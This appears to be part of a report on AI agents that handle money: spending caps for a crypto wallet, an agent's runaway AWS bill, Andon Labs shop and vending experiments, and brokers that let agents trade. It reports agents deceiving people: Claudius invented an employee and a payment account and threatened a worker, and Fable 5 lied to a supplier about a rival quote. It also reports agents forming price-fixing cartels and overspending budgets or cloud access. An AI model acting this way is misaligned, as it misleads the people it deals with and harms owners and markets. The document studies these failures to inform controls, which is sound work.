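Any one of several ordinary controls could have prevented the transfer, but they differ in how much they would have interfered with the gifts.

| Control | Would it have stopped the transfer? | Effect on the usual gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1,000 per transfer | Yes | None, as they were a few hundred dollars each |
| Balance check before and after buying | Yes | None |
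| List of approved recipients | Yes, unless the agent could add names itself | Ends gifts to strangers |
| One-hour delay | Only if Pash saw the pending transfer and cancelled it | Makes every gift an hour late |

A $1,000 cap is the best of these safeguards because it would have blocked the transfer whether the cause was a mistaken assumption about the purchase or a decimal slip. A balance check would have caught only the mistaken assumption.

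Hua and colleagues include per-payment caps and approved lists among the rules that a provider could promise its agent will follow, with a deposit that compensates users if the agent breaks them. A program can check these rules against the recorded payment without determining what the agent intended. Rules about permission are harder to check. Across three sets of test tasks, the researchers' system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when they changed the harness to record approvals and similar facts as structured data instead of leaving them in the chat.

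To cap transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet, a separate program has to hold the wallet key and refuse to sign large transfers. That program needs a price to convert tokens into dollars. If the price feed fails and the program treats the missing price as zero, 52 million tokens appear to be worth nothing and pass the check. Missing price data disabled one of Citigroup's warnings in much the same way. The program should refuse any transfer it cannot value. It should also limit the daily total, because an agent could otherwise send all the tokens in 442 transfers, each under the cap.

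A silent one-hour delay would probably not have prevented the transfer. Pash learned of the error when people on X began tagging him after the transfer, and nobody would have had a reason to look during the delay. The agent would probably not have reconsidered either, because it had no information that contradicted its belief. A delay would need to come with a message to Pash stating the amount in dollars, and would be most useful if it applied only to unusually large transfers.

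Pash's one limit was the $50,000 he had decided to risk, but the strangers' gift raised the wallet's paper value to roughly ten times that. A prepaid balance limits losses only if it stays near the amount the owner chose. A simple remedy is to move any excess automatically to a second wallet that the agent cannot use.

### A $6,531 bill for a $5 job

In May 2026 another agent cost its owner money through its own poor judgment, this time by renting computers. Lan Tian, a network engineer, described the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). DN42 is a network that hobbyists run, mostly on small, cheap servers, to practise the techniques that keep the internet connected. An operator who wanted to find out which machines on it were responding gave an agent a deadline and full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing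 by the hour.

The agent chose five large servers with 48 processors each, along with other services, to scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity in case of failure. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that it then submitted its setup template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

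The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894, about 29% of the original charge. Unlike a token transfer, a bill from a large company can be negotiated, though the company may refuse.

Like Lobstar Wilde, this agent acted without correct information about what its owner already had. A balance check would have helped less here, because AWS billing data can lag actual use by up to 24 hours. Even an agent that checked the cost before every step could have seen a figure close to zero all day. Budget alerts use the same delayed data, and InfoQ points out that they go off after the money has been spent.

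AWS logs the creation of each server within minutes, so an alert based on that log would have reached the operator while the bill was still small. Better still, an account's owner can forbid the larger types of server, which would have made the agent's first request fail. Limiting the number of small servers as well would have stopped the copies from piling up. Because these limits apply to the type and number of servers, they work even when nobody knows what the servers will cost.

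The operator drew a different lesson, according to Lan Tian's chat logs: "next time a better agent is needed."

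## Experiments with AI models that buy stock, run shops and negotiate prices

Since early 2025, researchers have given language models small businesses to run, some simulated and some real, to test whether better agents make fewer costly mistakes. Newer models usually earn more than older ones and seem to ruin the business less often. But they still order things nobody needs, including in 2026 experiments that used real money.

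Much of this work comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023 that gives AI agents real tools and budgets to see what goes wrong.

### Project Vend and the tungsten cubes

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered staff requests on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes on its cash and email wholesalers.

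Claudius had less purchasing authority than its instructions implied. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent and sent people to stock the shelves. These people could have refused a foolish order, but the experiment was meant to show what the agent would do.

According to Anthropic, the biggest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal much denser than lead. Others soon wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought a lot of them. Stocking items that customers had asked for was normal, but Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost and sold them for less than it had paid.

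Claudius also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

Correcting Claudius had little lasting effect. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them pointed out that they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to do the restocking.

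### A second phase, with a manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs then made several changes at once, moving Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5) and giving it a proper record of customers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered their goods. It still could not pay for stock itself, and a person had to approve each purchase.

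The shop improved and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before replying to a request. This raised its quotes and lengthened its delivery estimates, but made both more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. It acted as chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared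 many of its weaknesses.

Neither agent knew that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When an engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The total, $260, was too small for any sensible spending limit to block. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them about the law.

It is hard to tell how much of the shop's improvement came from the better models, because the tools and instructions changed too. Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which made them easier customers. When Wall Street Journal reporters tried the system in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its stock.

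Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI companies and related firms. Their sales totaled over $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help.

### A gift shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved its experiments out of offices. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a company credit card and $100,000. In mid-April it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. The agents order stock and hire staff, while people make the coffee and serve customers.

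Both agents bought strange things. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that The New York Times found Luna kept ordering candles. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and put them up for sale.

*The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the agent, Mona, ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. It also bought 120 eggs, though the kitchen had no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026).

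On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports ten orders to a single supplier within 48 hours and five missed supplier deadlines.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. When old orders no longer fit, she told Brooks, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a similar lapse. The same remedy would help Mona, whose harness could check its stock and pending deliveries before each order.

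Mona's mistakes also took up other people's time. It sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" when it needed to fix an order, and wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. Willison argued that a person should check such messages before they go out.

Neither business has made money. By 11 May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, so it had spent about $22,000. Much of that went on one-time costs, and the strange purchases were probably a small part of it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

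Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, a loss of about $8,000 a month. The news site SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reported that the shop earned far less than it spent on running the model and that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. If so, they apparently approved the purchase of a lot of candles.

### A simulated vending machine

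Tests in real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, introduced it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each step is easy, but the agent has to keep track of cash, stock and deliveries for months.

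An agent can't succeed by doing nothing. At $2 a day, its $500 lasts 250 days, and the simulation ends the business after ten missed payments:

$500 ÷ $2 a day + 10 days = 260 days

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the simulation once finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs, often because the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't. When it could not stock them, it decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

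Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's context window filled up. A larger window might therefore help Mona keep track of its napkins, but it might not prevent every failure of this sort.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 fee, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Some suppliers now charge unreasonable prices, or advertise one thing and try to sell another. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, customers demand refunds, and payments are final. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

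When Andon Labs launched this version in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 the following February. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times as much, though no one has achieved this result.

Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its weaknesses included dealing with other agents that tried to exploit it. In a test Andon Labs published that summer, three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is the highest of these scores, but it isn't directly comparable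 with the others because it comes from a different contest.

### Average scores and worst runs

An owner who gives an agent a budget should care more about its worst result than its average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. By July 2025, Grok 4 averaged $4,694 in the original simulation, and its worst run ended with $3,333. Its average was about twice Claude's, and its worst result was about seven times as high.

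It is unclear whether that has continued, because Vending-Bench 2 ranks models by their average alone. Five runs are also too few to reveal an uncommon disaster. If an agent ruins the business in one year out of twenty, the chance that five test runs all go well is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

A high final balance can also hide wasteful purchases, because a profitable agent can afford them. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. It would help an owner to know how many orders a competent buyer would have refused, and how much the largest of these cost.

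Agents sometimes raise their scores in ways that a real owner might regret. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price. In other simulations by Andon Labs, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A company whose agent did this in a real market could face penalties far larger than its savings on stock.

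### The pull of the first offer

A buyer can also lose money by choosing badly among honest sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In its main experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. Each customer agent received a request, searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for the offer it chose. The researchers invented the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how good each choice was.

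The best models came close to the ideal result when they had a perfect search tool that found the most suitable businesses. They did much worse as the market grew and the search became more realistic. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

People in a hurry often take the first acceptable offer too, and that can be sensible for a cheap item. But one of the main reasons to use an agent is that it can compare twenty offers in seconds. If most buyers' agents take the first offer, sellers will have more reason to reply quickly than to improve their goods or cut their prices.

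The loss on each purchase would be small and hard to notice. Forter puts the average order by a shopping agent at $218. If a patient buyer could have saved 10%, the agent overspends by about $22. Over 50 such orders a year, the customer would lose roughly $1,090 and have nothing to dispute, because every parcel contains what the agent ordered.

The simplest remedy is to have the harness collect offers for a fixed period and put them in random order before passing them to the model. Many firms similarly require employees to get several quotes before a large purchase.

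### Negotiating with someone else's budget

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested agents that bargain over a price. The researchers collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had one model act for the buyer and another for the seller. Two more models recorded the offers in each conversation and determined when the two sides had reached a deal.

The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget. Each product came with five possible budgets. For an invented laptop with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale price of $600, they would be:

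| Budget | How the researchers set it | A sensible result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 120% of the retail price | A deal at $1,000 or less |
| $1,000 | The retail price | A deal below $1,000 |
| $800 | Halfway between retail and wholesale | A deal at $800 or less |
| $600 | The wholesale price | A deal at $600, or none |
| $480 | 80% of the wholesale price | No deal |

Some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than their budget. Others knew the retail price but paid more than that when they had money to spare. The results also depended heavily on which model each side used, so a customer with a weaker agent could expect a worse deal.

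A limit in the payment system would catch only one of these mistakes. If the limit equals the budget, it will block a $700 laptop when the budget is $600, but it will approve paying $1,150 for a laptop that retails for $1,000 when the budget is $1,200. An owner can avoid overpaying by telling the agent to pay no more than the retail price and enforcing the real maximum separately, where the agent can't treat it as a target.

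Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with models from 2026, so the exact figures may be out of date, especially for the weaker models. Fable 5's false claim about a rival quote suggests that newer agents may bargain more aggressively, but it doesn't show whether they still take the first offer or exceed a budget.

### How companies control purchasing

Companies have long had to deal with employees who buy the wrong thing, pay too much or steal, and most use a few standard controls to do so.

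With an approval threshold, an employee can place small orders alone but needs a manager's consent above a certain amount, such as $1,000. Under separation of duties, one person orders goods and another approves the payment, so the second person can catch the first's mistakes or fraud. In a three-way match, the accounts department compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice before it pays.

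The table applies these controls to mistakes from the experiments.

| Mistake | Approval above a threshold | A second person approves each order | Three-way match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 napkins for a tiny café | Unlikely to catch it, as napkins are cheap | Catches it if that person knows the stock | Misses it |
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Catches it only if the threshold applies to the total | Probably catches it | Misses it if each order has its own delivery and invoice |
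| Assuming goods have arrived when they haven't | Misses it | Misses it | Stops payment until they arrive |
| Agreeing to exceed a budget | Catches it if the threshold equals the budget | Probably catches it | Misses it |
| Taking the first offer | Misses it | Catches it only if that person sees other quotes | Misses it |
| Selling cubes below cost | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The three-way match misses most of these mistakes because it checks the delivery and the invoice against the order, without checking whether the order was right. If the office manager's agent orders 40 pallets of paper instead of boxes, the warehouse receives 40 pallets, the supplier bills for 40 pallets, and the company pays $64,000 because the records match. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the order with what the office needed.

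Many companies use a purchase requisition, in which the person who needs the goods states what they want before anyone places an order. It works as a check on the order only if someone other than the buyer writes it. If an agent writes both the requisition and the order, it will probably make the same mistake in both.

Separation of duties has a similar weakness when both roles go to AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent delegates procurement, customer messages and logistics to other agents. This is a safeguard only if the agent that approves an order can spot what the buying agent missed, which Seymour Cash often failed to do. A simple program that compares each order with stock records and past purchases may be a better check than a second copy of the same model. For unusual orders, a person who knows the business would be better still.

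The loss on the tungsten cubes came from a mistake in the selling price, so none of these controls would have prevented it. A rule that blocks sales below cost would have. But shops sometimes sell at a loss on purpose, for example to clear old stock, so someone would need to be able to make exceptions.

### Small shops and larger companies

Companies may not be able to learn much from these experiments. Claudius sold goods from an office refrigerator to employees of an AI company who enjoyed fooling it. Andon Labs gives its agents more freedom than a cautious owner would, because it wants to find out how they fail. SFGATE's reporter thought that Andon Market was too poorly designed to produce proper results. Neither the shop nor the café has a comparable business run by people to measure it against, and many new cafés lose money even under experienced managers.

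But the same mistakes have recurred as the settings became more realistic. Agents in the 2025 simulation forgot their orders, and so did the agent in the Stockholm café a year later, which was buying real bread with real money. The café used a model from a different developer than Claudius did, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. Andon Labs' software could still contribute to it, since the company built both the simulation and the café's agent. Repeating the test with another company's software would help show whether it does.

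Andon Labs' businesses also provide the most detailed public evidence from 2026 on agents that order from real suppliers. Larger companies have published little about how often their purchasing agents make mistakes. Their agents may do better with proper stock records and experienced staff. They could also be making similar mistakes that nobody has noticed, because large companies don't display them as Andon Labs does on its "Hall of Shame" shelf.

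The sums in the experiments are small mainly because the goods are cheap. If napkins cost two cents each, 6,000 of them cost $120. The same quantity of $800 laptops would cost $4.8 million, although an order that large would need a manager's approval at almost any company. Frequent smaller mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a company's agent places 200 orders a day, averaging $400 each, and 2% of them are for things nobody needs:

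200 × 0.02 × $400 = $1,600 a day

Over 250 working days that comes to $400,000, and no single order would reach a $1,000 approval threshold. The company could return some of the goods or use them up later, so its final loss would be lower. It would have to check a sample of small orders or watch for stock that keeps piling up to notice the problem.

More evidence may come from outside Andon Labs. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want AI agents to run their companies on Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses. The agents get access to email, a phone, a web browser and the company's bank account.

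## Retail brokers that let AI agents trade, 2026

In 2026 several brokers that serve private investors began letting AI agents place orders in customers' accounts. Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, went furthest. Agents there can trade only with money that the customer has moved into a separate account, which caps most losses. The customer has to accept responsibility for every trade, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has to supervise the agent.

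### Connecting a model to an account

Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026, *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*). At first, customers had to bring their own agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving language models tools. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer pastes a Robinhood web address into the agent's settings, logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer, opens an "agentic" account and puts money in it.

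Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from an early version. Seven look up information such as balances, prices and past orders. The other three simulate, place and cancel orders. The simulation returns warnings before any money moves, but it can't check whether the customer wanted the trade.

The agent can read the holdings, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place orders only in the agentic account. The company that runs the model also receives whatever the agent reads and handles it under its own privacy terms.

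Robinhood at first let agents trade only shares. It soon added options, according to The Information, and later cryptocurrency. The comparison site Finder reports that agents still can't trade futures or place orders that combine several options.

On 29 September Robinhood announced a version that needs no setup outside its app (Robinhood (2026), *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*). The customer names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". A planned feature called Loops will let the agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

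By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure counts every use of its tools. That is about 200 uses per account per day, and most were probably requests for information. Finder gives later totals of about 200,000 accounts and $1.6 billion of trades since the launch, or roughly $8,000 per account.

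### Limits, approvals and warnings

Robinhood gives customers several ways to limit or stop an agent.

| Control | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent trades only the money in it | Losing all of that money, or more if the account can borrow |
| Trade limit | The customer caps how much the agent trades at a time | Many trades just under the cap |
| Approval of each trade | On by default for in-app agents; not yet available to everyone with an outside agent | Bad trades that the customer approves |
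| Alerts and activity feed | The customer's phone shows each trade | Trades that have already happened |
| Disconnect button | The agent can send no new orders | Orders it has already sent |

Switching off Robinhood's in-app agent did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received, under the *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the agent before its release. The terms for customers may differ, but customers who disconnect an agent may also need to cancel any open orders separately.

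Customers accept that an agent may "misinterpret instructions, act on incomplete or outdated information," and behave unexpectedly. They also accept that its trading may be hard to stop in real time, and that they bear all the losses. Robinhood promises that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. It is unclear how they would do this for an outside agent, since the customer gives the instruction in ChatGPT or Claude and Robinhood may receive only the resulting order.

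The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets when a US broker fails. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) notes that this protection does not cover a bad trade at a broker that is still in business.

### Other brokers

eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, Roberts reports. ThinkMarkets, a broker that operates in several countries, released a similar connection in June, and the British firm IG Group followed, according to Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. Of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections, nine accept Claude, which adds to the concern about herding.

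Finder compared the disclosures of five US platforms and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The platforms differ more in what the customer approves. At Public, the customer checks the instructions and approves each agent before it starts. SoFi offers Composer, which carries out fixed strategies that the customer has reviewed. Webull accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures, which Robinhood does not allow.

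Composer's approach helps when an instruction is ambiguous, because the customer can see how the software has interpreted it before any money is at stake, and the interpretation stays the same afterwards. A general-purpose agent may interpret the same instruction differently from one day to the next.

### A misread instruction to sell

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in an agentic account, and the agent buys 100 shares at $50. The customer writes, "Sell half if it falls 10%," meaning that the agent should sell 50 shares, once, if the price drops 10% below the $50 purchase price. The agent interprets this as an instruction to sell half of the remaining shares every time the price falls 10% in one day.

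Now suppose the price falls 4% a day for ten days:

| | What the customer meant | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3, price $44.24 | Sell 50 shares for $2,212 | Nothing |
| Day 10, price $33.24 | 50 shares and the cash, worth $3,874 | 100 shares, worth $3,324 |
| Loss | $1,126 | $1,676 |

The misreading costs $550. None of Robinhood's controls would have revealed it, because approvals, alerts and trade limits all depend on an order, and the agent mistakenly placed none. A customer who heard nothing for ten days might assume the rule was working.

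In a rising market, the same misreading causes the agent to sell too much. Say the price climbs to $70, drops 10% in a day to $63, recovers, drops to $63 again and finally reaches $80. The customer's rule would never have applied, since the price stayed well above $45, and the 100 shares would be worth $8,000. The agent sells 50 shares on the first drop and 25 on the second, and ends up with:

75 × $63 + 25 × $80 = $6,725

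The customer has still made money, so they may never notice the missing $1,275. An approval request could help here, but only if it shows the purchase price next to the current price.

An account that holds only shares bought with the customer's own cash can't lose more than $5,000, but this cap doesn't limit how much the agent trades. A shopping agent with a prepaid $5,000 has to stop once the money is spent, but a trading agent can reuse the money from each sale, so it can make a thousand small losing trades with the same $5,000.

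Borrowing weakens the cap. If the agent had borrowed another $5,000 and bought 200 shares, the ten-day fall would have left:

200 × $33.24 − $5,000 = $1,648

The loss doubles to about $3,352. If bad news instead cut the price from $50 to $20 overnight, the shares would be worth $4,000 against a debt of $5,000. The customer would lose the whole deposit and still owe $1,000. Brokers normally sell a borrower's shares before that happens, but they can't if the price drops while the market is closed. Robinhood's agreement for its testers allowed for accounts with borrowing and warned that testers could lose more than their initial investment.

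An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price for a limited time. The buyer can't lose more than they paid for the option, so the $5,000 cap still holds. But an option's price can fall 10% on a day when the share moves only 1% or 2%, so the agent's daily rule might apply repeatedly. After five such days, the agent would have sold all but 1/32 of the holding.

Someone who sells an option can lose much more. If the agent sold the right to buy 100 shares at $50 without owning them, and the price jumped to $120, honouring the deal would cost $7,000. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, although the ban on orders that combine options rules out many of these.

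The customer could avoid the original misreading by having the agent place a standing order with the broker on the first day, to sell 50 shares if the price reaches $45. That turns a vague sentence into two numbers the customer can check before the price moves. The order also works if the agent crashes or forgets the instruction. It should include a minimum price, since stop-loss orders without one sold shares for pennies in the 2010 flash crash.

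### How models have traded

An agent that understands its instructions perfectly may still trade badly. The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Six models each got $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with no human help. These contracts track a coin's price, never expire and make it easy to trade with borrowed money.

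Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading statistics and the state of its account, but no news. It could buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position, and it chose how much to trade and borrow. All six had the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
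| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives different figures for the four losing models, with GPT-5 down $6,267 and Grok down $4,531. The two outlets may have checked the account balances at different times. By either set of figures, the six models together lost more than a quarter of their $60,000.

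Trading costs explain part of the losses. Nof1 found that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. In the contest itself, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. If each trade were worth three times the account and cost 0.1% of its value to open and close, fees alone would take about 51% of the account over 238 trades and 11% over 38.

Claude lost heavily despite trading little, perhaps partly because it traded with borrowed money. On 19 October, with an account worth $10,259, it bought about $67,000 of bitcoin futures. A price fall of less than 4% would have made the exchange close the position. The price rose, and by early the next morning Claude's account was up 23%, but two weeks later it had lost 42%.

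The University of Hong Kong business school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks starting in April 2026. Each model began with $100,000, which may have been simulated, and had the same live prices, tools and borrowing terms. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. DeepSeek was one of three models that made more than 1,000 trades each, and it borrowed relatively heavily. GPT-5.4 took small positions and roughly broke even.

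In Alpha Arena, an earlier version of DeepSeek made a profit and an earlier version of GPT came last. The models and markets had both changed by the second test, so neither result disproves the other. Qwen made the largest profit in both tests, but a customer who chose DeepSeek because of its profit in the first would have had the largest loss in the second.

### Why a short contest can't identify a good trader

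A simple calculation shows how easily luck could produce a winner like Qwen in Alpha Arena. Suppose all six models have no skill, and that each account typically moves up or down by 5% a day. That is a cautious assumption, given that Claude's account gained about 20% in 16 hours. Over 17 days, the typical move is:

5% × √17 ≈ 21%

An account with no skill behind it would then gain 22% or more about 14% of the time. If the six accounts moved independently, the chance that at least one of them did so would be:

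1 − 0.86⁶ ≈ 60%

So even if none of the models has any trading skill, the winner is more likely than not to have a return as high as Qwen's. Qwen may still have been skilled, but 17 days is too short a period to tell. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that one run was too small a sample.

Longer tests help more slowly than one might expect. Take a model with real skill that gains 0.1% on an average day, in an account that typically moves by 2%. For its average gain to stand out clearly from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors, the test would have to last:

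(2 × 2% ÷ 0.1%)² = 1,600 days

The test would take more than four years, and developers replace their models every few months. Running many copies would not shorten it much, because they would all be trading in the same market at the same time. Results also depend partly on chance in how the instructions are worded. Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes to the wording had large effects, so a model that won with one prompt might have lost with another.

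A model's trading habits become clear much sooner than its skill. A few weeks are enough to see that it trades hundreds of times or borrows several times the money it has. A customer can restrict both by not letting the agent borrow and by limiting its trades per day.

### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and Stephen Lynch, wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins about trading agents (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). The letter doesn't name Robinhood but repeats the wording of its disclaimers. It describes a gap in oversight. Registered brokers have duties to their customers but state that they do not control, supervise or audit the agents, while the AI developers, whose models make the decisions, have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

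In the letter, the lawmakers asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether the SEC had required any limits on funding or order size, and whether its existing powers were sufficient. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

Rule 15c3-5 narrows this gap because whichever broker sends an agent's order to an exchange must still apply the rule's pre-trade controls. Those controls could catch an order for a million shares from a $5,000 account. They would not catch a misread instruction to sell that led to an order for 50 shares, because such an order looks ordinary. They also cannot help when an agent fails to send an order.

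Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and likens following one to asking the internet or a friend. Sophie Gerber, who runs the regulatory reporting firm TRAction, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission are responsible for its actions "as though you did it yourself". This view is reasonable when customers connect their own agents, because the broker didn't choose the model, write the instructions or see the conversation.

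That argument is less persuasive for the in-app agents that Robinhood announced three months after the letter. Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools and data. The agents also place orders, which a friend who gives a stock tip usually doesn't do. Robinhood's agreement for employees called the agent "a first-party experience" and said that Robinhood logged every prompt and response, partly to monitor compliance. The product page still carries the disclaimer that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

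FINRA has at least told brokers that agents acting without human validation are a risk they need to manage, according to Finder.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February 2026, before Robinhood's launch. The briefing is meant to help national regulators supervise firms consistently, and covers pre-trade controls, testing, outsourcing and, more briefly, AI (ESMA, 2026). It includes lessons from a review of firms' controls after a mistaken Citigroup order set off the 2022 crash in Nordic shares (Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*). It also gives guidance on hard and soft blocks. The briefing isn't binding, but the law firm CMS advises companies to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory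 Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm decides some aspect of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The definition excludes algorithms that only choose where to send orders or process trades afterwards. A language model that decides how many shares to sell, or when, seems to fit the definition.

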